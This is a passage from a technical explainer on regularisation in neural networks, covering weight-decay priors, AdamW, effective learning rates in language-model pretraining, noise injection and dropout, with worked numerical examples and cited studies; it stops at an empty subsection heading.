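### Penalties as prior beliefs

Any penalty amounts to an assumption about which solutions are plausible before seeing the data. Bayes' rule makes the connection exact: the probability of the weights given the data is proportional to the probability of the data given the weights, multiplied by the prior probability of the weights. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum. Suppose the targets have Gaussian errors of variance σ², and the prior for each weight is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance s². After multiplication by σ², the sum is

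½ Σ (t − f)² + (σ²/s²) × ½ Σ w_i²

plus a constant. This is weight decay with λ = σ²/s². A larger λ is appropriate when the labels are noisy or when there is good reason to expect small weights. If E is an average over n examples instead of a sum, λ must be divided by n as well, so the right value falls as the training set grows. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, arrive at the same penalty from information theory. If a sender transmits the weights in a code designed for a zero-mean Gaussian of fixed width, the length of the message grows in proportion to the sum of their squares.

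Other priors lead to other penalties. These differ most clearly in their slope, which is how hard they push a weight towards zero.

| Penalty for each weight | Push at w = 0.1 | Push at w = 1 | Push at w = 10 | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, ½w² | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | Most weights are of moderate size and none is very large |
| Absolute value, \|w\| | 1 | 1 | 1 | Many weights are negligible and a few are large |
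| Weight elimination, w²/(1 + w²) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.002 | A weight is either negligible or free to take any size |

The squared penalty pulls less on a weight as it approaches zero, so the weight shrinks without reaching zero. The absolute-value penalty pulls equally hard on weights of any size. For a single weight with curvature h, the minimum of ½h(w − w*)² + λ|w| is w* moved towards zero by λ/h, or zero if |w*| is less than λ/h. With h = 10 and λ = 4, the shift is 0.4, so a weight of 2 becomes 1.6 and a weight of 0.3 becomes 0. The squared penalty ½λw² would give 1.43 and 0.21. The absolute-value penalty therefore removes weights during training, much as pruning does afterwards, but it also shrinks the large weights that remain.

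Weight elimination avoids most of that shrinkage. Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman (1990) proposed it in *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting* as a penalty on network complexity, and used it to forecast sunspots and currency exchange rates. The penalty for each weight, w²/(w₀² + w²) in its general form, levels off at 1 once the weight is large, so the total roughly counts the weights in use. The designer chooses w₀, the scale that separates small weights from large ones. However, the cost function can gain extra local minima, because the penalty exerts almost no pull towards zero on a weight that is already large.

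A designer with beliefs about the function the network computes can also penalise its slope or curvature directly. A slope penalty averages the squared derivatives ∂f/∂x_i over the training inputs, and a curvature penalty does the same with second derivatives. For the wave f(x) = A sin(kx), the average squared slope is A²k²/2 and the average squared curvature is A²k⁴/2, so tripling k multiplies the slope penalty by 9 and the curvature penalty by 81. A curvature penalty is therefore especially severe on the rapid wiggles a network needs to fit noisy targets exactly, but it is zero for a straight line. For a linear network the slopes are the weights, so the slope penalty reduces to weight decay that excludes the bias terms.

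These penalties can encode specific knowledge about a problem. Bishop's example is character recognition, where the designer knows that a small shift or rotation of an image should not change its label. Penalising changes in the network's output under such movements can reduce variance a lot and add little bias, because the correct output does not change either.

### Why one λ is not enough

Simple weight decay, like magnitude pruning, depends on the units of the inputs. In the floor-area example, after the switch to square feet, the network can make the same predictions with first-layer weights on that input that are 10.8 times smaller. The penalty on those weights is then about 116 times smaller, although the function has not changed. To keep the penalty the same, the designer would have to multiply λ by 116 for those weights and leave it unchanged for the others.

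Rescaling the target causes a similar problem. If prices are expressed in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, the output weights grow by a factor of 1,000. The squared error and the output-weight penalty both grow by a factor of a million, so they stay in balance. The first-layer weights do not change, however, so their penalty becomes a million times weaker relative to the error.

Bishop's remedy is to give each group of parameters its own λ, for instance one for the first-layer weights, one for the first-layer constants and one for the second-layer weights. Rescaling the data then changes only the best values of these λs, and the network can still represent the same functions with the same relative penalties.

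### Choosing λ

Held-out data can guide the choice of λ, as they do for the number of hidden units. With a single λ, trying ten values takes ten training runs. With three separate λs, trying every combination of ten values for each takes 1,000 runs, or 10,000 with ten-fold cross-validation.

David MacKay's evidence method chooses λ from the training data alone. The evidence for a value of λ is the probability that the model gives to the observed targets, averaged over all the weights that the prior allows. A very small λ means a very broad prior, which spreads probability over so many functions that little is left for those that match the data. A very large λ rules out the functions that fit. The evidence is highest in between, and MacKay's procedure finds the peak by repeating three calculations, where n is the number of training examples and n_eff the effective number of parameters:

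- s² = (sum of squared weights)/n_eff
- σ² = (sum of squared errors)/(n − n_eff)
- λ = σ²/s²

In the undetermined directions, the weights are small only because of the penalty, so they provide no information about the right s². The first formula therefore divides by n_eff. The second formula corrects for training errors that are too small because a model with n_eff adjustable directions fits some of the noise.

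For the network with eigenvalues 100, 10 and 1, suppose that w* equals 1 in each direction and that the sum of squared errors over 20 examples is 40 at w*. If λ starts at 4, n_eff is 1.88, which gives s² = 0.79, σ² = 2.30 and a new λ of 2.92. Repeating the calculation gives 2.84, after which λ hardly changes.

Bishop recommends this approach because it can adjust several λs at once during training without setting aside validation data. But it relies on the Gaussian assumptions and the quadratic approximation, and it requires the eigenvalues of the Hessian, which take a lot of computation for a large network.

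A cheaper shortcut uses the resemblance to early stopping. Rögnvaldsson (1998), in *A simple trick for estimating the weight decay parameter*, estimates λ from the weights at the early-stopping point, as the length of the error's gradient divided by twice the length of the weight vector. The formula follows from the fact that the gradient of the error and the gradient of the penalty must cancel at a minimum of the penalised cost. (The factor of two appears because this penalty is λ Σ w², without the half.)

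### Weight decay in AdamW

With plain gradient descent, adding the squared penalty to the cost function is equivalent to shrinking every weight at each step. The two differ for Adam, the optimiser that underlies most language-model training. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradient. When the penalty is in the cost function, Adam divides the penalty's contribution too. If two equally large weights have typical gradients of 10 and 0.1, the penalty would shrink the first about 100 times more slowly.

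Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that a squared penalty and weight decay are not equivalent for adaptive optimisers. They proposed AdamW, which computes the adaptive step from the gradient of the error alone and separately subtracts γλw from each weight, so the decay shrinks all weights at the same rate. They also showed that, for a simplified optimiser whose divisors stay fixed, this is the same as a squared penalty with a different strength for each weight. On a quadratic error with no interactions, a weight with divisor d_j settles at h_j/(h_j + λd_j) times its unpenalised value. The λ in AdamW is therefore not the λ of the prior, although both are called weight decay. Most language-model developers who publish their settings use a weight decay of 0.1, according to Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model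 Plasticity*.

### Faster training when there is nothing to overfit

The classical case for weight decay does not apply to most language models, which read each piece of text about once and have many more training tokens than weights. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained a 124-million-parameter model for 50,000 steps and found almost no gap between training and held-out loss, even without weight decay. Yet λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.3 both gave a lower final training loss than λ = 0. A penalty that only restricted the fit could not do that, because it would lower variance but raise training error.

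They explain the effect by the size of each step relative to the size of the weights. Modern networks rescale the signals between layers, so multiplying a layer's weights by a constant changes the output very little, and the effect of a step depends on how far it turns the weight vector. An Adam step has about the same length whatever the size of the weights, so it turns a vector of length 50 twice as far as one of length 100. The effective learning rate is therefore γ/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Without weight decay, the weights keep growing during training, so the effective learning rate falls faster than the designer intended.

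To test this, D'Angelo and colleagues trained the model without weight decay but raised the learning rate to reproduce the effective learning rate of the decayed runs. The loss curves matched, but only in 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, a common format that keeps 7 bits of each number's fraction instead of 23, the runs with the raised learning rate diverged. Weight decay also prevented divergence in ordinary bfloat16 training at a learning rate of 0.001, where all three runs without it failed.

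Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, confirmed the matching result much more precisely, on models of up to a billion parameters. In 26 comparisons between runs with different learning rates and weight sizes but equal effective learning rates, the average gap between loss curves was always below 0.005. Changing only the random seed in one representative setup produced gaps of 0.011 to 0.016. Removing a weight decay of 0.1 and adjusting the learning rate to compensate produced a gap of 0.0048. The match depends on the network's design and became much looser when they removed some of its normalisation.

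The effective learning rate also explains why the benefit appears late. With larger steps, the network learns the pattern in the data faster, but each step also adds more random error because it uses only a small batch of text. Early on, this error often outweighs the faster learning, so the run with weight decay has the higher loss. As the learning rate falls towards the end of training, the error shrinks and the run with weight decay reaches a lower loss than the run without it. D'Angelo and colleagues call this a bias–variance trade-off, but they use the terms as they are used in optimisation, where bias is the remaining influence of the starting weights and variance is the error from random batches. Neither measures how predictions differ between training sets.

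Liu and colleagues obtained an even lower final loss by letting the weights grow faster late in training, so weight decay does not help here by making the weights small. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, also found that less decay late in training helps, but gives a different reason. On a quadratic error with curvature a and minimum c, constant decay takes the weight to ac/(a + λ), which is c multiplied by Bishop's shrinkage factor. When data are plentiful, there is little variance for this shift to remove, so it only adds error. Apte's rule multiplies the decay by the current learning rate as a fraction of its peak, so the decay fades out as training ends. With this rule, a model of about 930 million parameters reached the same validation loss in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000, about 30% fewer. Removing the shift may not have caused the speed-up, because the rule also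 stopped the weights from shrinking late in training, and larger weights lower the effective learning rate.

Setting λ for a large model is difficult because repeating the training run for each candidate is too expensive. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, observe that AdamW's weights are a moving average of past updates over about 1/(γλ) steps, which is 10,000 steps when γ = 0.001 and λ = 0.1. They found that the best averaging period, measured in passes through the data, stays roughly constant, so the best λ falls as the dataset grows. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, found that for language models trained on one pass of text, the best λ doubles when the batch size doubles, and roughly halves when the amount of text quadruples for a model of fixed size. The gains from tuning can be small. For a model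 of 111 million parameters, tuning λ reduced the loss from 2.810 to 2.805.

### Effects on the gap between training and test error

Weight decay has a different effect when a network sees the same examples many times. D'Angelo and colleagues trained an image classifier for a fixed 5 million steps on datasets ranging from 10,000 images, repeated about 500 times, to 5 million images seen once. On the smaller datasets, the network reached zero training error with or without weight decay, but weight decay lowered its test error. The gain must therefore have come from better generalisation.

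The penalised cost E + λΩ does not fully explain this gain either. Networks trained with the same λ but different learning rates reached the same training loss and weight length, and so the same penalised cost, but their test errors differed. The best results required a large learning rate early in training. D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that weight decay stops the training loss from falling to zero while the learning rate is high, which keeps the steps noisy, and that this noise favours networks whose outputs change little when the weights change. On one image dataset, the best results came when the product of the learning rate γ and λ was about 0.005, which supports the idea that the two settings act together. D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that weight decay is never useful as an explicit penalty in modern networks. Their experiments support this for large image classifiers and one-pass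 language models, but not for the small or nearly linear models that Krogh and Hertz analysed.

Language models trained repeatedly on the same text also depend more on weight decay. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares billion-parameter models trained once on 96 billion tokens with models trained 96 times on one billion tokens. Removing weight decay severely worsened the validation loss of the standard next-word models trained on the repeated data.

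Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks*, explain how such an improvement could arrive long after the network has fitted its data. They divide the space of inputs into cells, one around each training example, and bound the test error by three parts:

- the data error, which is how badly each example's target represents the true function across its cell
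- the optimisation error, which is how far the network is from fitting the training targets
- the prediction variation, which is how much the network's output changes within a cell

Once training has made the optimisation error small, weight decay keeps shrinking the bound on prediction variation, multiplying it by about 1 − 2γλ at each step. With γ = 0.01 and λ = 0.01, the bound halves in about 3,500 steps, and with λ = 0.001 in about 35,000. This gives a mechanism for grokking, in which a network fits its training data quickly but predicts new data well only after much longer training.

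The shrinking stops at a lower limit that depends on the architecture, the gradient of the training error and the value of the penalised cost. The theory covers plain gradient descent with squared error, not AdamW, and Wang and colleagues present its account of grokking as qualitative. Prediction variation also differs from variance, because it compares one network's outputs at neighbouring inputs rather than the outputs of networks trained on different samples. The analysis does not cover the suppression of label noise that Krogh and Hertz proved, because the data error includes the label noise and does not change during training.

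In one-pass language models, weight decay may matter for more than the training loss. Han and colleagues trained models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters with different values of λ, then trained them further, or fine-tuned them, on specific tasks such as medical and mathematical questions. With 20 training tokens per parameter, validation loss before fine-tuning was lowest at λ between 0.5 and 1.0, depending on the model, while the average result on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning was best at 1.0 for every model. With 140 tokens per parameter, the corresponding values were 0.1 and 0.3. The model with the lowest validation loss was therefore often not the best one to fine-tune. Han and colleagues also report that stronger decay reduced overfitting on the training data, but their experiments do not separate this effect from the change in effective learning rate. Liu and colleagues limit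 their own claim to the loss, since two models with matching loss curves may still respond differently to further training.

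## Adding noise during training

Bishop proved that adding a small random vector ξ to each input x during training, while keeping the target t unchanged, has almost the same effect as adding the slope penalty to the cost function. The noise variance η² is the penalty strength.

### From input noise to a slope penalty

Take a network with a single input, and let ξ have mean zero and variance η². If ξ is small, a Taylor expansion gives the prediction at the disturbed input:

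f(x + ξ) ≈ f + ξf′ + ½ξ²f″

Here f, f′ and f″ are the prediction, its slope and its second derivative at x. Subtracting t, squaring, and keeping terms up to ξ² gives

(f(x + ξ) − t)² ≈ (f − t)² + 2ξ(f − t)f′ + ξ²f′² + ξ²(f − t)f″

Over many draws of the noise, ξ averages to zero and ξ² to η², so the average error is

(f − t)² + η²f′² + η²(f − t)f″

With several inputs and independent noise on each, the slope term η²f′² and the curvature term η²(f − t)f″ become sums over the inputs. (Bishop's paper prints the curvature term with an extra factor of ½, which expanding the square does not produce. The slip is harmless because the term drops out.)

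The slope term is the slope penalty with λ = η². The curvature term can be negative, and this can make the formula fail. Suppose f(x) = cos(10x) and the target at x = 0 is 0.9. The prediction there is 1, so the squared error is 0.01, the slope is zero and the second derivative is −100. With η = 0.1, the curvature term is 0.01 × 0.1 × (−100) = −0.1, and the formula gives an average error of −0.09, which is impossible for an average of squares. The true average is about 0.29. A program that minimised the formula directly could lower its value without limit by sharpening the peak.

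Bishop removes the curvature term by averaging over targets. If the data contain many examples with nearly the same x, their targets average to g(x), and the term becomes η²(f − g)f″. Without noise, the best possible f is g itself. With noise, the best f differs from g by an amount proportional to η², so the curvature term is proportional to η⁴. Halving η divides the slope term by 4 and the curvature term by 16. For small noise only the slope term matters near the best fit, and training with noise has the same solution as minimising

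E + η² × average of Σ (∂f/∂x_i)²

The two costs still differ for networks far from the best fit. Individual targets may lie far from the prediction, as long as the differences average out at each x. For a linear model, f″ is zero, so the curvature term vanishes and the two costs match exactly.

Bishop's argument also gives a way to train without noise or a penalty. The designer trains an ordinary network to its minimum w* and then corrects the weights by −η²H⁻¹∇Ω, where ∇Ω is the gradient of the slope penalty and H is the Hessian of the error. This works only for weak penalties. Applied to weight decay, the formula gives a shift of −(λ/h_j)w*_j, whereas the exact shift is −λ/(h_j + λ) × w*_j. For λ = 4 and h_j = 100, the two shifts are 4% and 3.8% of the weight. For h_j = 1 they are 400% and 80%, so the correction fails in the poorly determined directions, where the penalty shrinks the weights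 most.

The proof concerns only the error function that training minimises, so it does not show whether noise improves generalisation. For evidence on that, Bishop relies on experiments by Sietsma and Dow (1991), in which adding noise during training improved predictions on new data.

### Where the small-noise argument breaks down

Whether noise is small depends on the distance over which the network's output bends. For the wave f(x) = sin(kx), with every target on the wave, noise adds an average error of 1 − e^(−k²η²/2) over a full period, while the slope penalty is k²η²/2. The two are close only when kη is small.

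| kη | Error added by noise | Slope penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.118 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 4.50 |

The error from noise matches the penalty for low-frequency waves. For high-frequency waves, the penalty keeps growing while the error from noise levels off at 1, so noise injection discourages the most rapidly varying functions less than the supposedly equivalent penalty does.

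Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997), in *Noise Injection*, analysed this for Gaussian noise. Averaging a function over Gaussian noise smooths it in the same way as heat conduction evens out the temperature along a metal bar, with η² in the role of time. Using the mathematics of heat flow, they showed that the accuracy of the Taylor approximation depends on how smooth the network is globally. A penalty derived from that approximation therefore matches the effect of the noise least closely when the network is rough, which is when the penalty is most needed. They suggest that combining input noise with a smoothness penalty might help.

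The large-data assumption is harder to satisfy. Bishop derives the result in the limit of large data sets, but in most real training sets each input occurs only once. The average target at that input is then its single target, including any label noise, and the curvature term vanishes only if the network's output equals that target. *Staying on the Manifold* (Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis, 2025) likewise states that the equivalence holds when the network fits the training data perfectly. But such a network has also fitted the label noise, which the designer wanted to prevent. If the fit is imperfect, some of the curvature term remains.

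An (1996), in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, disagrees with Bishop and describes the penalty terms from input noise as "related to, but distinct from" those of regularisation. An also derived the effects of noise added elsewhere, showing that small output noise cannot improve generalisation because it adds only a constant, its own variance, to the squared error. In simulations on one regression and one classification problem, input noise helped on both, weight noise helped only on the classification problem, and other kinds had practically no effect.

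### What noise of any size does

The Taylor expansion is unnecessary for a network flexible enough to compute any function. Let q(ξ) be the probability density of the noise, and let example m have input x_m and target t_m. Averaged over the noise, the cost is

(1/n) Σ_m ∫ (f(x_m + ξ) − t_m)² q(ξ) dξ

Now describe each disturbed input by its position z = x_m + ξ. Any training example can land on a given z, and example m does so with density q(z − x_m). The cost becomes

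(1/n) ∫ Σ_m (f(z) − t_m)² q(z − x_m) dz

An unrestricted function can take any value at each z, so the best value at one z does not depend on the others. Setting the derivative with respect to f(z) to zero gives

f(z) = Σ_m t_m q(z − x_m) / Σ_m q(z − x_m)

The best prediction at z is a weighted average of the training targets, with the most weight on examples close to z. Statisticians call this kernel regression. Koistinen and Holmstrom discuss its connection with noisy training in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*.

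The noise width η is thus a smoothing width. Suppose three examples at x = 0, 1 and 2 have average targets 1, 3 and 2, and the label noise has variance 1. The table shows the prediction at x = 1, where the correct value is 3, for Gaussian noise.

| η | Share of the example at x = 1 | Average prediction | Squared bias | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
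| 0.5 | 0.79 | 2.68 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 2.18 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 1.30 |

With narrow noise, the network reproduces the single target at x = 1, including all of its label noise. With very wide noise, it predicts the mean of the three targets everywhere, which is stable but wrong. The best of these widths is 0.5, but if the label noise had a variance of 0.1, the sums of squared bias and variance for widths 0.25 and 0.5 would be 0.10 and 0.17, and the narrowest noise would be best.

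The formula also shows that the slope penalty does little to restrain a very flexible network on finite data. As η approaches zero, the weighted average becomes the target of the nearest example, so f becomes a step function that is flat around each training input. Its slope at every training input is zero, so the slope penalty is also zero, even though the network has memorised every target. Real networks rarely reach this solution because their limited size and training time also smooth the function.

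### Choosing the direction of the noise

Gaussian noise with the same variance in every direction blurs the training data equally in all directions, which is wasteful or even harmful when the data occupy only a thin region of the input space. Weather station locations, for example, have three coordinates but lie on the surface of a sphere.

In *K-Nearest Neighbors Directed Noise Injection in Multilayer Perceptron Training* (2000), Skurichina, Raudys and Duin added noise to each training example only in the directions of its nearest neighbours from the same class. They tested the method on small networks with three hidden units and artificial data with up to 12 inputs, repeating each experiment at least 50 times with different training sets and starting weights. When the data varied in only a few directions and the training set was small, directed noise gave lower errors than ordinary Gaussian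 noise. It had no advantage when the data filled the whole space. Using two, three, four or five neighbours made little difference.

Jacobsen and colleagues compared four kinds of noise on surfaces whose shape they knew exactly. They tested ordinary noise, noise along the tangent plane at each example, and two kinds that stay on the surface, a step along the shortest path and a random walk. With tangent-plane noise, the slope penalty applies only to the part of the slope that runs along the surface, so the network can still change steeply in directions where there are no data.

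They trained a network with three layers of 64 units on 200 points from each surface (40 for a deformed sphere) and averaged the results over five runs. On the Swiss roll, a rolled-up sheet, the test error relative to training without noise was 0.62 with noise along the tangent plane, 0.47 with shortest-path steps, 0.46 with the random walk and 1.00 with ordinary noise. The weighted-average formula suggests why ordinary noise didn't help. Neighbouring layers of the roll are close together in space but far apart along the sheet, so ordinary noise mixes unrelated targets.

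On the other five surfaces the gains were small or absent. Errors ranged from 0.91 to 1.24 times the baseline, with standard errors of 0.08 to 0.26, and on a thin ring every kind of noise gave a higher average error than no noise. The method is therefore promising for strongly folded data, but in most applications the surface is unknown and a designer would first have to estimate it.

### Dropout as a penalty that depends on the data

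Dropout disturbs by multiplication. In a linear model that predicts Σ β_j x_j, dropout sets each input to zero with probability δ and divides the surviving inputs by 1 − δ, which keeps the average input unchanged. The disturbed input has a mean square of x_j²/(1 − δ), so its variance is x_j²δ/(1 − δ). Since the inputs drop out independently, the average squared error is

(f − t)² + δ/(1 − δ) × Σ_j β_j² x_j²

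This is exact for any δ. It is a squared penalty with a separate strength for each weight, proportional to the average square of its input. Unlike weight decay, the penalty from dropout on the inputs does not depend on their units, because a change of units that makes x_j larger makes β_j smaller by the same factor.

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, extended the result to logistic regression, which predicts the probability p that an example belongs to a class. To second order, the penalty is

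½ × δ/(1 − δ) × Σ p(1 − p) Σ_j β_j² x_j²

where the first sum runs over the training examples. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a prediction of 0.5 and only 0.0475 for one of 0.95, so confident predictions make large weights cheap. (Bishop's penalty for cross-entropy, f′²/(f(1 − f)), contains the same factor in disguise, because it equals f(1 − f) times the squared slope of the log-odds.)

Suppose a document classifier has an input for each word, equal to 1 if the word occurs, and that δ is 0.5. A weight of 2 on a word that occurs in 100 documents, each with a predicted probability of 0.5, adds ½ × 100 × 0.25 × 4 = 50 to the dropout penalty. The same weight on a word that occurs in four documents, each with a predicted probability of 0.95, adds 0.38. Weight decay penalises the two weights equally. Dropout should therefore do better than weight decay when rare inputs carry much of the information.

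Wager and colleagues tested this with 50 useful inputs, each active 4% of the time, among 1,000 useless inputs that were always active. With 75 training examples and both methods tuned, dropout classified 55% of test examples correctly and weight decay 53%, averaged over 100 runs. Among the test examples with an active useful input, the figures were 73% and 66%. The design favours dropout, but it isolates the predicted mechanism. Because dropout's penalty does not depend on the labels, they could also estimate it from unlabelled documents, which improved on the best earlier results for a standard set of film reviews.

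The second-order formula was accurate for most of training on a text problem with 22,000 inputs and 1,000 examples, but became less accurate once the predictions were very confident. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (Long, 2014) found that the exact penalty for linear classifiers, unlike a squared penalty, can stay bounded while the weights grow to infinity and can fall as a single weight moves away from zero. The paper also constructs some data sources that provably suit dropout better and others that suit a squared penalty better.

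There is also theoretical support for the expected effect on variance. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) reviews an earlier analysis of models for document topics, which found that an error term due to variation in the training set shrinks faster with dropout than with ordinary training. The error also includes a term related to document length, and in some situations the bias is small.

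Noise on the hidden units produces similar penalties. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) let the variance of the noise on a unit grow as |h|^α, where h is the unit's output. In a network with one hidden layer, the added error is the sum of each squared outgoing weight times |h|^α. With α = 0 this is weight decay on the outgoing weights, and with α = 2 it has the form of the dropout penalty. When networks with three hidden layers learned four separate functions of four inputs, their connections split into four groups if α was 1 or 2 but not if it was 0. Stronger noise made the split clearer and raised the test error.

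### Noise on the weights

The expansion behind the pruning scores also gives the effect of random disturbances to the weights. If each weight w_i changes by a random amount with mean zero and variance η², the slope terms average to zero, and so do the products of different weights' disturbances. What remains is

average ΔE ≈ ½η² Σ h_ii

The sum of the diagonal entries of the Hessian equals the sum of its eigenvalues. Weight noise therefore penalises the curvature of the training error and favours flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the error.

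Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2022), in *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection*, asked what this penalty amounts to in particular models. For squared error it has the same form as Bishop's result, with weights in place of inputs:

η² × average of Σ [(∂f/∂w_i)² + (f − t) ∂²f/∂w_i²]

They proved that, for small noise, the part with the second derivatives does not affect the solution if the model's output is linear in each weight taken separately, as in a network without S-shaped functions. They proved the same for a model with enough parameters to fit every target, since f − t is then close to zero at the solution.

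The smallest example is f = w₁w₂x. With independent noise on both weights, the average squared error is exactly

(w₁w₂x − t)² + η²x²(w₁² + w₂²) + η⁴x²

Only the product c = w₁w₂ affects the predictions. For a given c, the smallest value of w₁² + w₂² is 2|c|, so training with weight noise effectively minimises (cx − t)² + 2η²x²|c|. The second term is an absolute-value penalty, which can set c to exactly zero, so noise can produce networks that are easy to prune. When w₁ and w₂ are matrices, Orvieto and colleagues obtain a penalty that favours products of low rank.

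The η⁴ terms become a problem in wide networks. With M such pairs side by side, they add up to Mη⁴x². For η = 0.1 and x = 1, the sum is 0.001 for ten pairs and 1 for ten thousand, yet it does not depend on the weights and so does not guide training. Orvieto and colleagues found this kind of explosion in wide neural networks. They avoid it by adding noise to only one layer at each step, which removes the products of two noise terms. With this change, networks trained with small weight noise generalised better than those trained with plain gradient descent, across a variety of shallow and deep networks.

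### Variance that the noise itself adds

The derivations so far average over all possible disturbances, but a training run uses one draw at a time. For a single weight w with x = 1, t = 1 and input noise of variance 0.25, the averaged cost is (w − 1)² + 0.25w², which is lowest at w = 0.8. Gradient descent on half the squared error, with a new disturbance at every step, keeps fluctuating around this value. The standard deviation of w is about 0.09 with a learning rate of 0.1 and about 0.03 with a learning rate of 0.01. Two runs on identical data therefore end with different weights, and an explicit penalty would not have added this variance.

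Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber (2024), in *Dropout Regularization Versus ℓ2-Penalization in the Linear Model*, proved that with dropout in linear regression, the weights approach the penalised solution exponentially fast on average over runs. But each run keeps some extra variance around that solution, however long training lasts, if the learning rate stays fixed and every input is correlated with at least one other. Their upper and lower bounds on this variance are both proportional to the learning rate. The extra variance disappears when the inputs are uncorrelated, or when the designer averages the weights over all training steps.

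A simplified form of dropout computes the error with all the inputs and then updates only a random subset of the weights. If the data determine all the weights, this version converges to the ordinary least-squares solution, with no penalty. The randomness acts as a penalty only if it reaches the prediction, because the penalty is the variance that the noise adds to the prediction.

Using too few noise draws causes a similar problem. Skurichina and colleagues showed for simple statistical classifiers that noise is equivalent to a penalty only as the number of noisy copies per example goes to infinity. With fewer copies, their randomness adds to the variance. In the group's earlier simulations, weight decay worked better than noise. Data that vary in few directions require even more copies, since most of the noise points in useless directions.

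Leblanc, Lebel and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Suffices for Parameter Noise Injection in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, reduced the randomness in weight noise with almost no extra computation. The usual method draws the noise once for a whole batch of examples. Separate draws for each example average out better, and they don't require separate copies of the weights. Gaussian noise of variance η² on a layer's weights changes each of the layer's sums by Gaussian noise of variance η²‖x‖², where ‖x‖ is the length of the layer's input, so the program can add that noise directly to the sums.

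They tested the method on CIFAR-100 with a small network of two convolutional and three fully connected layers, averaging five runs per setting. The test error was 69.9% without noise, 65.1% with shared noise at its best strength and 62.4% with separate noise. Separate noise did at least as well as shared noise at all seven strengths. More elaborate schemes, which adapted the noise of each weight to its past gradients, had errors between 62.1% and 64.6%. Averaging 128 draws per step gave an error of 62.6%, against 61.9% for one draw, so the randomness of a single draw did no visible harm. Differences this small mean little, since plain separate noise with one draw gave 61.9% in one experiment and 62.4% in another.

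The gains were much smaller on two text classification tasks, which represented each document by its word frequencies. Noise reduced the error from 8.4% to at best 8.3% on news topics and from 11.1% to 11.0% on film reviews. Other methods add noise to text by masking or replacing words instead of changing numbers. The CIFAR-100 network was weak, with more than 60% of its answers wrong, so its results do not show how much weight noise would help a strong image classifier.

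### Alternating clean and noisy training

Larger image networks gain less from noise, at least on clean test images. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Sampson, Wiemann and colleagues (2026) trained networks with noise for one epoch after every five clean epochs. They used either Gaussian noise or "impulse" noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, and took smaller training steps during noisy epochs. They trained a WideResNet from scratch on CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs, and further trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer that had already been trained on ImageNet. Each result is an average of five runs.

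On CIFAR-100, the error on clean test images fell from 25.7% to 24.9% with Gaussian noise and to 24.8% with impulse noise. Each figure has a standard error of 0.3 or 0.4 points, so the gain is only about twice its uncertainty. On ImageNet, impulse noise lowered the ResNet-50's clean error from 25.8% to 25.1%, and Gaussian noise lowered the transformer's from 20.1% to 19.5%. The less suitable noise for each model lowered the error by only 0.3 points for the ResNet-50 and 0.1 for the transformer. When combined with some other training techniques, the less suitable noise made the transformer slightly worse.

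The improvement was larger on damaged images, such as blurred, snowy or badly compressed ones. Training with Gaussian noise reduced the average error on damaged CIFAR-100 images from 52.6% to 47.5%. Some of this gain is expected because the test includes noisy images, but the error still fell by 3.9 points when Sampson and colleagues left those out.

Sampson and colleagues explain the gains partly by a Taylor expansion like Bishop's. Unlike Gaussian noise, impulse noise does not average to zero, because it tends to darken bright pixels and brighten dark ones. This adds a term that depends on the slope of the loss. But with up to 65% of the pixels replaced, the expansion can only be a rough guide. They also believe that noisy epochs push training out of narrow minima and that clean epochs restore the detail. In their comparison of schedules, alternating training beat both clean-only and noise-only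 training, which is consistent with this explanation but does not test the mechanism separately.

Changing the size of the noisy steps had opposite effects on clean and damaged images. The table gives the CIFAR-100 errors for Gaussian noise. The scale is the size of the noisy steps relative to the clean ones.

| Scale of noisy steps | Error on clean images (%) | Error on damaged images (%) |
|---|---|---|
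| No noisy epochs | 25.7 | 52.6 |
| 0.4 | 24.9 | 47.5 |
| 1.0 | 25.6 | 45.1 |
| 2.0 | 26.9 | 43.5 |
| No scaling | 27.6 | 43.1 |

A designer who tuned the noise on clean held-out images would choose a scale near 0.4, but one who expected damaged images would choose much stronger noise.

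## The three routes compared on one linear problem

The approximations in the earlier sections are exact for linear regression, so bias and variance have short formulas. Suppose n training examples have targets t = w·x plus label noise of variance σ², where w is the vector of true weights. If the training error is half the sum of the squared differences between targets and predictions, its Hessian is H = XᵀX, where X is the input matrix with one row per example. Writing the weights in terms of the eigenvectors of H splits the problem into separate directions. The eigenvalue h_j is the sum of the squared inputs along direction j.

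We compare the three routes by the squared difference between the prediction and the true average target, summed over the training inputs. This error excludes the label noise in new targets.

### Bias and variance in one direction

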